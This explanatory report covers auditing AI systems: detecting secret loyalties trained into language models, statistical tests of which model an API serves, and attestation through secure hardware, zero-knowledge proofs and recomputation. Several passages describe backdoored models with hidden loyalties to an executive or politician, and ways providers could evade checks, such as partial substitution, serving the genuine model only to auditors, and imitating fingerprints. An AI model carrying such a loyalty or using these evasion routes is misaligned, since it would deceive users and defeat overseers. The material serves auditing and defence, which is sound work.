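The first three rows cover 1,350 answers with no detections. The researchers used only ten prompts per method, so better questions might have worked, but repeating the same ones probably would not have. Knowing the politician helped, but knowing the condition did not.

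At a success rate of 10%, an auditor who knew the politician would need to ask about 29 times to have a 95% chance of getting at least one true confession. Recognising it would be harder, because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties to satisfy the questioner. Lamerton and Roger therefore counted an answer only if it correctly named the politician, the condition and the behaviour. Even with those details, the AI judge flagged 106 answers as confessions, of which a human check confirmed 71, and a real auditor would not have the correct details to check against.

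The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. It failed to bring out the loyalty at the first three levels, but with full information it succeeded in 40% to 50% of audits of the main models. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, so an auditor who tested only the original might have wrongly accused its developer of giving it a hidden loyalty.

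Comparing politicians reduces that risk. Lamerton and Roger repeated a fully informed audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in A's place. The five simple methods succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts for A, and in 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others. Those numbers are small, but A also stood out in Petri's scores on three of four measures.

An auditor without inside information could try the same comparison on many candidates. Running 20 audits for each combination of 50 possible principals and 20 possible conditions would take 20,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. But if each audit cost $5, the total would be $100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. A bigger problem is that the right combination might not be on the list.

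### What auditors could do with more access

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated how worrying each conversation was in random samples of 100 from the training data. When 12.5% of the data came from the set that taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating belonged to that set. At 6.25%, three of five did, and at 3.125%, one of three did, though even one correctly flagged conversation may be enough to start an investigation.

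Every sample also produced two false alarms, which would matter more in a larger dataset. If only 100 conversations in a million taught the loyalty, a monitor with a 2% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20,000 and correctly flag at most 100. Searching the flagged conversations for the names of likely principals would shorten the list. However, Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might teach a loyalty through data that looks harmless, which neither the monitor nor the name search would catch.

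The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that technical researchers should make secret loyalties a priority. Such loyalties are designed to escape the public pressure that can deal with those a company admits to. The paper describes Grok 4, without naming it, as a model that "systematically" consulted one person's views, which is a stronger word than the scattered examples justify.

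The paper's reason for optimism is that a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. A hidden goal could be almost anything, but fairly few people and organisations are able to plant a loyalty in a leading model. Executives, staff with access to training, major investors and governments would be the obvious candidates for an auditor to check first.

Its research agenda has five parts:

- building more test models, including some with broader loyalties
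- measuring how well existing defences work against them
- studying which ways of installing a loyalty are practical
- protecting safety monitors from tampering
- finding and removing loyalties in finished models.

Most of this work would be much more effective with access that ordinary outside testers lack. With the weights, an auditor could examine the model's internal activity as it processes text about different people, and check whether it treats one of them as an authority to obey. In an earlier experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Lamerton and Roger cite, auditors found a hidden objective this way, while direct questioning failed. Other researchers have used probes, like the one in Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, to detect models with simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger did not try either method on their own models, so it is unknown how well either would work on a narrow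 loyalty.

A model may treat its owner differently for innocent reasons, which makes hidden loyalty harder to test for. Grok's training data includes a great deal about Musk, including the fact that he owns xAI. An auditor would need to compare how Grok treats Musk with how it treats similar people, such as the heads of rival companies, and look for signs of obedience as well as familiarity.

Earlier saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, would help to separate these explanations. An auditor could ask each checkpoint the same questions about the same people. If the model began to favour one person between two checkpoints, the auditor could look up what data the company added in that interval and who added it. The comparison would also show whether the model had given loyal-looking answers from the start, as the smallest Qwen model did.

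The questions would have to be about likely principals, because in ordinary conversations Lamerton and Roger's fine-tuned models were almost indistinguishable from the originals. A general comparison of checkpoints could easily miss the change.

All of these methods rely on accurate records. A person with enough control over training could delete logs or tamper with both the monitor and the model. The position paper therefore recommends strict limits on who can change the training process, with no exception for executives, and evaluation tools from a source independent of the developer. It also suggests that governments buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised model would not reach every department.

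### From small models to frontier models

Lamerton and Roger's largest model is tiny by 2026 standards. Their experiment is better evidence about whether outsiders could find a hidden loyalty in a frontier model than about whether an insider could put one there.

The detection results probably carry over in part to larger models. The largest model tested has about 20 times as many weights as the smallest, but the loyalty appeared about as often in both, and black-box methods failed on both unless the auditor knew which politician was involved. Whatever the model's size, a rare behaviour has to come up in a test before an auditor can see it. A more capable model may also be better at recognising tests, but auditors would have more capable AI agents too, and a developer could run far more than 20 audits.

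Lamerton and Roger controlled every step and had no colleagues to deceive. Someone secretly installing a loyalty in a frontier model at a large company would have to get it past other staff, who are still a strong check, and through later rounds of training. The experiment suggests that loyalties are harder to teach than backdoors, since a simple backdoor reached nearly 100% reliability with far less training.

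The loyalty was also unreliable outside the researchers' own test conversations. In versions trained on more diluted data, it appeared in 56% to 65% of those conversations but in only 3 of 300 Petri audits, even though the auditor had full information in 60 of them. This unreliability makes a loyalty harder to find, but also less useful to its owner, because nobody planning a coup could depend on a model that so rarely favoured them. Better training might make the loyalty more reliable, and the position paper's agenda includes the question of whether current methods could produce a general loyalty.

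The results strengthen the Defense Department's argument in the Claude Gov dispute that any supplier could hide a backdoor in a model before delivery. A model with a narrow loyalty could easily pass the department's own tests, which use prompts that resemble real work.

### A private variant inside the public model

Most of the private variants described so far differ from the public version in features an auditor could in principle compare, such as the weights, filters or system prompt. Grok's politics came partly from its system prompt, since removing the prompt made its answers more neutral. A secret loyalty in the weights could give insiders a private service without a separate version for an auditor to compare.

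Suppose a company's public model refuses to help with hacking but has a hidden disposition to help the company's chief executive do it. The executive and the customers use the same product, with the same name, weights and instructions, so neither comparing version names nor proving that the right version had answered would reveal the disposition. The system card could also describe every test accurately, provided no tester had met the condition that triggers the model's help.

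Auditors would be very unlikely to find a hidden loyalty by checking random conversations. If one conversation in ten million met the condition, a random sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of including one. They would do better to pose as many different users and compare how the model treats the same request from the chief executive and from a stranger.

The executive's model has a weakness because it must have some way of recognising the executive. An auditor who can imitate that person convincingly might receive the same help. Claiming to be the chief executive would probably fail, since a careful plotter would expect that trick first. The auditor may therefore need to know what the model accepts as proof. Lamerton and Roger's models did not have this weakness, because they responded to the user's views and plans, whoever the user was.

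## Testing from outside which model an API serves

Checking a model for hidden loyalties, or for anything else, helps customers only if they get the model that the auditor checked. An outsider can test this by sending prompts through an API and comparing the answers with those of a reference model known to be genuine. A single answer proves little because language models generate text partly at random, so the tester collects many answers from each source and tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

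Companies that sell access to other developers' models can save money by substituting a cheaper model or by quantizing the original, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory and computing. Quantization may make the answers worse, and customers often don't know about it.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Statisticians call this kind of comparison a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to apply it to language models. The auditor gives both models the same prompts and measures how alike the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test then calculates

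$$D = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

Here *P* is the reference model, *Q* is the model behind the API, and *k̄* is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, one from each of the models in the brackets. If *P* and *Q* are the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so *D* is close to zero.

Suppose two reference answers match at 14 positions on average, two API answers at 18, and one of each at 13. Then *D* is 14 + 18 − 2 × 13 = 6. To find out whether 6 could be luck, the auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them in two at random and recalculate *D*, many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a *D* of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ. This keeps the false alarm rate, the chance of flagging an honest API, to about 5%. The test's power is its chance of catching a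 real difference.

Gao and colleagues needed only the text of the API's answers and a genuine copy of the model to produce the reference set. They tried the test on five openly available models from Meta and Mistral, which they quantized or altered with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words). With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the median power was 77.4%. The test detected nearly every complete swap of one model for another, except for pairs within Meta's Llama family, about a quarter of which could go undetected.

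They then tested 31 commercial services selling four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a false alarm rate of 1%, so fewer than one of these would be expected by chance. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

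A difference of that size does not prove that Perplexity had substituted another model, because the test measures how much the answers differ, not why. Providers' disclosures also predicted the results poorly. Only two providers had announced changes that would affect the answers, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

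### How often resellers serve the wrong model

More recent studies have looked at services that resell closed models such as GPT-5. Outsiders do not have the weights of these models, but an auditor can use the developer's official API as the reference.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These are unofficial services that sell access to leading models, including in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services, mainly with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and identifies the known model whose answers are most similar.

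Of the 24 model listings, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known answers, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. False flags at that rate would account for about one of the 11 mismatches. But the trial used only six set-ups, and real services vary more.

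In four of the 11 cases, the answers resembled a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Cost-cutting does not explain these four, and careless routing or an error by the tool seems more likely than fraud.

The fingerprinting tool matched all three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right name, but they answered only about 37% of questions in a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The researchers could not establish the cause. The services may have changed a setting that matters for hard questions, or the tool may have missed a substitution. Either way, a hospital that relied on the fingerprint would have got a much worse product than it expected.

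Gateways, which offer many companies' models through a single account, also vary widely. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them by asking 55 questions, five times each, and using a classifier trained on official answers to identify the model. On OpenAI's own API, the classifier identified the model as GPT-5 97% of the time. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure was between 89% and 97% at five, and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% at the other four.

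A hidden instruction or a lower limit on reasoning could also make GPT-5 write differently, so the figure of 13% does not mean that another model wrote the other 87% of the gateway's answers. But the gateways' documentation disclosed no such practices, and the classifier was accurate in trials on 24 official models. It also did not misidentify any of five other models as one it was built to recognise. Lin and colleagues did not name the gateways and measured them at one point in time, so a customer cannot use the results to choose a gateway.

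These studies of intermediaries are good evidence that some resellers provide something other than what they advertise, but they don't measure how often this happens at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose own APIs were the standard of comparison.

### When only some answers are substituted

A provider trying to avoid detection would replace only some of the answers. In 2025, Will Cai and colleagues studied how providers might evade tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work, saying that a provider can use a quantized copy, replace randomly chosen answers, or give special treatment to questions from well-known benchmarks. Asking a model for its name does not solve the problem, because the reply does not reliably distinguish sizes, versions or quantized copies.

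Partial substitution is hard to detect because the genuine answers dilute the evidence. Suppose the auditor scores each answer on some statistic, such as how predictable its words are, and the two models' averages differ by *d* standard deviations. If the provider substitutes a share *f* of the answers, the overall average moves by only *f* × *d*. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power then needs about

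$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{f \times d}\right)^2$$

answers from the API. The two numbers on top come from the bell curve, and correspond to the false alarm rate and the power. The formula assumes that the auditor already knows the genuine model's average, which is realistic for anyone who can generate plenty of reference answers.

If the two models' answers differ on average by one standard deviation, an auditor needs 7 answers to detect a provider that substitutes the other model on every request, and about 620 if it does so on 10% of requests. Halving the share of substituted requests quadruples the number of answers needed.

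Some substitutes are easier to catch. If, for example, half of the cheaper model's answers contain something the genuine model would almost never write, the auditor can ignore the average and wait for one such answer.

| Share of answers substituted | Answers needed when comparing averages | Answers needed when looking for a telltale |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 3 |
| 10% | 620 | 32 |
| 5% | 2,470 | 64 |

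If a single telltale in 64 answers is enough to raise the alarm, the false alarm rate stays below 5% only if the genuine model produces a telltale in fewer than about one answer in 1,250.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) derives both patterns and shows that real pairs of models can follow either. Its method, IRIS, asks a model for random digits or coin flips, because language models are bad at being random and each has its own biases. IRIS does not need the model's weights, but it needs a trusted source of the genuine model's answers. Among 17 commercial models, telling a typical pair apart took about 64 queries at 5% substitution and 32 at 10%, so halving the share only doubled the number of queries.

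Those figures come from a comparison of honest and diluted services that did not fix the false alarm rate in advance. A stricter version of the test used 80 queries and caught 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. That result excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, because the two models were too similar or the claimed model's answers were not distinctive enough. Many of the excluded pairs were close relatives, and customers would be least likely to notice a substitution between such models.

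### Tests that use ordinary questions

A dishonest provider could learn to recognise unusual prompts, or the same prompt sent ten times, and send only those to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to avoid this by sending each prompt to the API only once and taking the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The auditor also needs the genuine weights, and uses them to generate 100 answers to each prompt. The test scores each of the 101 answers by how high its words tend to rank in the genuine model's list of likely next words. It then ranks the API's answer against the other 100. If the API serves the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. A cluster at one end suggests a different model.

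Zhu and colleagues tried the test on small models from Meta, Mistral and Google, varying the substituted share from 0% to 100%. The test's average power across that range was 39% to 64% when the substitute was a heavily quantized 4-bit copy, and 86% to 90% when the provider had added a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules. But it flagged only about 5% of cases with the more lightly quantized 8-bit copies of the Mistral and Google models, roughly what false alarms alone would produce. The researchers did not test it against a provider that knew how the method worked.

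*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addressed a problem that had made such tests hard to trust. Honest providers choose different settings for temperature (how randomly the model picks words), for discouraging repetition, and for the standard system prompt. Each setting changes the answers, so a test that allows for only one set-up may flag honest providers.

Their method also needs the genuine weights, and scores how unlikely each API answer is under the genuine model. Changing the settings tends to shift all the scores together, while substituting another model adds a few outliers. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. To set the limit, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible settings and counts the outliers under each. For the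 long answers from one model, the limit was 5 in 200, so a sixth outlier would trigger a flag.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 services that appeared to be serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B honestly. The test's false alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any service. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges. To measure how reliably the test detects substitution, they mixed answers from the claimed model with real answers from other models. The table shows how often the test detected a substitution rate of 10% in 200 requests when the provider claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B.

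| Substitute | Caught, short answers | Caught, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model served by different companies. In long answers, the test caught the developer's copy only 7% of the time, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. A provider that quietly kept an old version in service to save money might therefore go undetected.

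Mei and colleagues also adapted the two earlier tests to allow for the same range of honest settings. In the main short-answer trials, neither the rank-based test nor the 2024 test then detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests. Mei and colleagues invented a competing method, but there is a plausible reason for the result. A test that must pass every honest setting needs a higher limit, and small amounts of cheating then fall below it.

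### A watermark that needs the provider's help

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test that requires the provider's cooperation. The test relies on a watermark in the reasoning summary, the short account of its thinking that a model may show beside its answer. Before launch, an auditor gets access to each model and uses a secret key to pick about 30% of the vocabulary for it. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words more often. Later, the auditor can count those words in any summary and check whether the count fits the model the provider claims to be serving.

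The researchers tested this method on three Qwen 2.5 models and one Llama 3.2 model, all with 7 billion weights or fewer. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected 97.5% of substitutions on general questions and almost all substitutions on mathematics and programming questions. For the pair of models that was hardest to tell apart, it detected 87.4%.

A provider could defeat the check in several ways. The simplest is to have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show which model wrote the answer unless something else links the answer to the summary. A provider could also collect genuine summaries and train a cheaper model to imitate them. In the worst case, the auditor accepted 63% of these fakes. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced detection to 79% on average.

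### Why honest services fail and dishonest ones pass

All these tests detect differences in text, and many such differences have harmless causes. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies serving the same open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, because of quantization and differences in the low-level software that runs the model. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed the API-TAIL test in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues left the settings that discourage repetition out of their calibration, the test flagged the developer's own service 27% of the time.

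A test can flag a service because of a trivial difference. The 2024 test flagged a service run by Hugging Face in every trial. Zhu and colleagues then noticed that the service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

If most providers are honest, even a well-calibrated test will wrongly flag some of them. Suppose 10 of 100 services cheat, and a test has 70% power and a 5% false alarm rate. It will catch 7 of the cheats and wrongly flag 4 or 5 of the other 90, so about four in ten of the flagged services will be honest. Repeating the test removes false alarms caused by chance, but those caused by a missing space or an unusual setting will recur. An auditor should therefore ask a flagged provider about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

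A pass is also limited evidence, because it covers only the account, the prompts and the week of the test. A provider could serve the advertised model to a known auditor's account and a different one to everyone else. Other researchers have shown that a provider could also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's fingerprint. Cai and colleagues concluded that low rates of substitution are a reason to rely on trusted hardware, which the next section covers, instead of outside tests.

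These tests can also miss differences in safeguards, because they mostly use harmless prompts, which would not trigger a classifier. The Anthropic contractors who had unfiltered access used the same weights as other users, so their service would probably have passed a test of model identity.

The need for a reference is the biggest obstacle with closed models. Only Anthropic has Claude's weights, so an outsider who wants to check Anthropic's API has nothing independent to compare it with. Using the official API as the reference works for catching resellers, but it assumes the developer is honest.

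Gao and colleagues suggest that outsiders compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones, which requires no access to the model's weights. Anyone who had saved a few hundred of GPT-4o's answers in early April 2025 could probably have shown later that month that the model had changed, but they would have needed a different test to find that it had become sycophantic.

### Private models are out of reach

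None of these methods can detect a model that a company serves only to someone else. As long as the private model does not influence the public one, the public API's answers have the same distribution whether or not the private model exists. A test based on those answers will therefore flag a private model equally often in both cases, so its power cannot exceed its false alarm rate, even with a million prompts instead of 200.

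No amount of questioning the public versions of Claude would have revealed Model 2 before Anthropic disclosed it, and the same would be true of a model reserved for a chief executive.

People with access to a private variant can test for differences more easily, because they can compare it directly with the public model. An approved customer of OpenAI's Daybreak programme could send the same prompts through an ordinary account and an approved one, then use a two-sample test to see on which subjects the answers differ. An employee could do the same with an internal model and the public one. Either would need the company's permission to publish the results, or would have to be willing to publish without it.

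## Version attestation: proving which model ran

Version attestation is technical evidence that an answer came from a specific version of a system. It requires the provider's cooperation, unlike the statistical tests that outsiders can run, but it can settle questions those tests leave open, such as whether a developer's own API serves the model that an auditor tested.

### Fingerprints, commitments and signatures

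Attestation starts with a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file of any size. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same number, but changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

A developer that publishes a model's fingerprint commits to a specific set of weights without revealing them, and can no longer pass off other weights as the ones it meant. The usual place to publish the fingerprint is a transparency log, a public record whose keeper can add entries but cannot rewrite old ones without detection.

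A digital signature shows who made a statement. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a chip's maker puts a secret key in the chip, the chip's signature can serve as evidence of what it ran.

These tools do not stop a provider from running a cheap model and attaching an expensive model's fingerprint to the answers. Preventing that requires a way to link each answer to the fingerprinted model. The main candidates are secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputing a sample of answers.

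### One protocol from audit to answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full protocol that uses secure hardware called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This sealed-off part of a computer encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter what is inside.

1. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs a hash of the software together with the new public key. The developer and the auditor check this signature before they send anything.
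2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer cannot train the model on the questions.
3. The enclave hashes what it received, runs the test and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. This statement goes into a transparency log.
4. To serve customers, a new enclave fetches the statement from the log. The developer loads the model, and the enclave stops if the fingerprint does not match.
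5. A user sends an encrypted question. The enclave returns the answer with a signed record of the model's fingerprint, the question, the answer and the audit result.
6. The user's software checks the signature and compares the record with the log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on an Amazon enclave without a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI. It produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. They expect GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

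The enclave's limited memory also forced them to store the weights at 4-bit precision. Partly for that reason, the model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% on the GPU. Their protocol lets a developer audit a reduced copy like this one and then serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from it. The statement doesn't prove that the two would get the same audit result, so a small mismatch remains between the model audited and the model served.

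### Secure hardware

Enclaves on recent GPUs already slow models down much less than the prototype did. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran another small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 with the enclave on and off. With 64 requests at once, the enclave reduced speed by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request it reduced speed by 15%, but providers mostly care about busy servers.

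Users of such a service trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. They also need someone to have inspected the software, because they learn little from a signed hash of unknown software. Schnabl and colleagues compare their published software to that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a working service that handles AI requests from Apple's devices. Apple designs the chips and runs the servers, so its users still have to trust Apple for both.

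Model size is another limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current secure hardware is generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. The 2.9% figure comes from a model small enough for one GPU and may not hold for a model spread over many.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a checker that they did a calculation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs or relying on a trusted chip. It works because checking a calculation can be far easier than doing it.

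Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. Once the provider has committed to *C*, the checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Multiplying grids 4,096 numbers wide takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. If any number in *C* is wrong, a test with a random *r* will almost certainly detect it. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, which also cover the model's other steps and tie the weights to a published commitment.

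These proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November 2026. The company developed it with academic and industry collaborators and tested it on the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

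FlashProve's guarantee is narrower than those figures suggest. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that by default a proof covers only one token, the most likely next token in a text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither mode confirms that the provider sampled words at random in the way it promised, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply.

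Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the sampling and the stopping point. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds and about 6 cents' worth of computing, or 41 to 50 times the cost of generating them. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak secret weights, so for now Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

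Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. On a standard text, the most likely next token in Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. The version a provider can prove it ran is therefore also a variant, and auditors should test it rather than the original.

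Methods that need less computation give a weaker guarantee or leave more work to the user. The "lightweight" proofs reveal only selected parts of a committed calculation and take 12 milliseconds to check, but they expose some of the weights. *Maverick* (2026), which was tested on Llama 4 but is otherwise unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, requires no extra work from the server. The user's computer checks the server's matrix multiplications as they arrive, using 3.3 gigabytes of stored data instead of the model's 400.

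### Recomputing a sample

An auditor can also run the model again. The provider logs every question and answer and publishes fingerprints of the records. The auditor then picks some records at random and recomputes their answers. Because the fingerprints are public, the provider cannot rewrite a record after learning that the auditor chose it.

Running the same model twice on the same prompt often gives different outputs, because computers round at every step and the order of the steps varies with how busy the server is. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely word.

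Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for rounding by sharing the randomness. A model gives each possible token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. The software adds a random number *gᵢ*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

If the provider and the auditor start from the same random seed, they get the same *gᵢ* and should almost always pick the same token. When their tokens differ, the auditor measures how far the total for the provider's token is below the highest total. Suppose the auditor's totals are 9.42 for "cat", 9.40 for "dog" and 3.10 for "piano". If the provider's answer contains "dog", the gap of 0.02 is probably due to rounding, but rounding doesn't explain the gap of 6.32 for "piano".

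In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from its 4-bit copy almost perfectly. Small changes in temperature were harder to detect when the provider and the auditor used different kinds of GPU. The method requires no extra computation from the provider, and an auditor can often process a finished answer three to five times as fast as a model can write one.

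*TOPLOC* (2025) instead has the provider store a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activity for every 32 tokens. Its developers reported that it caught every change of model, prompt or precision they tried, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed a competing method, say it misses subtler changes such as some quantization. Their stronger objection is that a provider could write any text it liked, run the genuine model over it and store the resulting fingerprints. A shared seed prevents this because the text must also match the random choices the seed produces.

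A sample can miss rare cheating. To have a 95% chance of catching a provider that alters a share *f* of its answers, an auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

random checks, assuming each check is reliable. That is about 300 if the provider alters 1% of answers and 3,000 if it alters 0.1%. If it altered only 100 answers in a billion, all to one politician, 3,000 checks would almost certainly miss them. Checking 1% of all answers would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

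Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs cheaper. At FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's computing bill.

| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputing a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | An enclave loaded the fingerprinted software and weights and produced the answer | The committed weights produce the answer, or part of it | The checked answers fit the model, so most others probably do |
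| Whom to trust | The chip's maker, and whoever guards the machines | Whoever wrote the checking software | The auditor, who needs the weights, and whoever ensures that the log is complete |
| Computing cost | About 3% on a busy server with a small model | About 72 times ordinary use for FlashProve, and 94 at the heaviest load | Almost nothing for the provider; the auditor reruns the sample |
| When the user knows | At once | After a minute or more | After the audit |

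Zero-knowledge proofs still require some trust. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

### What the fingerprint has to cover

A fingerprint of the weights could have missed the hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5, because the safeguard's methods for weakening answers could leave the main weights file unchanged. Forethought warns that a company could use such methods to make a model less honest about a sensitive subject or more favourable to a government, and could apply them to a single political party or person.

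The developer therefore needs to commit to the whole deployed system:

- the weights, including any small add-ons
- the system prompt, with the rules for filling in parts that vary, such as the date or a user's saved notes
- the classifiers and the scores at which they block a request
- the routing rules and every model they can choose
- the tools and the harness
- settings such as numerical precision, temperature and the limit on reasoning.

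It can hash each component, join the hashes end to end (written ‖ below) and hash the result:

$$F = H(h_{\text{weights}} \,\|\, h_{\text{prompt}} \,\|\, h_{\text{filters}} \,\|\, h_{\text{routing}} \,\|\, h_{\text{tools}} \,\|\, h_{\text{settings}})$$

Changing any component changes *F*. By publishing the separate hashes too, the developer can show which component changed without revealing its contents.

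Each answer also needs a record of what happened to that request. When Fable 5's filters hand a question to Opus 4.8, the signed record should name Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's human feedback platforms had produced records listing the classifiers that ran, anyone who read the record of a single exchange would have seen that none had run. Tools are harder to cover, because an enclave can sign the web page that a model read but cannot guarantee that the next user will get the same page.

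No existing proof system covers all this for a frontier model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove which hidden prompt, precision and reasoning budget a provider used, while keeping the prompt and the weights secret. Its main full-scale demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the work on secrecy is unfinished.

A matching fingerprint shows that a system is the same as before, not that it is safe. If the routing code already contained a rule favouring one customer when the auditor tested the system, or the weights already contained a secret loyalty, the fingerprint would still match at every later check, so somebody still has to read the code and test the model.

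Forethought proposes that companies publish "system specs", which describe how the whole system should behave, and pledge not to use undisclosed interventions. Auditors could then test a system against its spec, and an employee who found an undisclosed intervention would have a clear breach to report.

### Updates and trade secrets

AI companies update their systems often, and every update produces a fingerprint that has no audit result yet. The separate hashes show which component changed. When Anthropic added the 25-word limit to Claude Code, a log would have shown a new system prompt and unchanged weights, but not that the product had got worse. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have appeared as new weights under the same model name.

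Auditors could publish rules stating which test results still apply after each kind of change. A company should not have to delay an urgent security fix for an audit, so the log could mark the new version as untested until the auditor has tested it.

FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, and that commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

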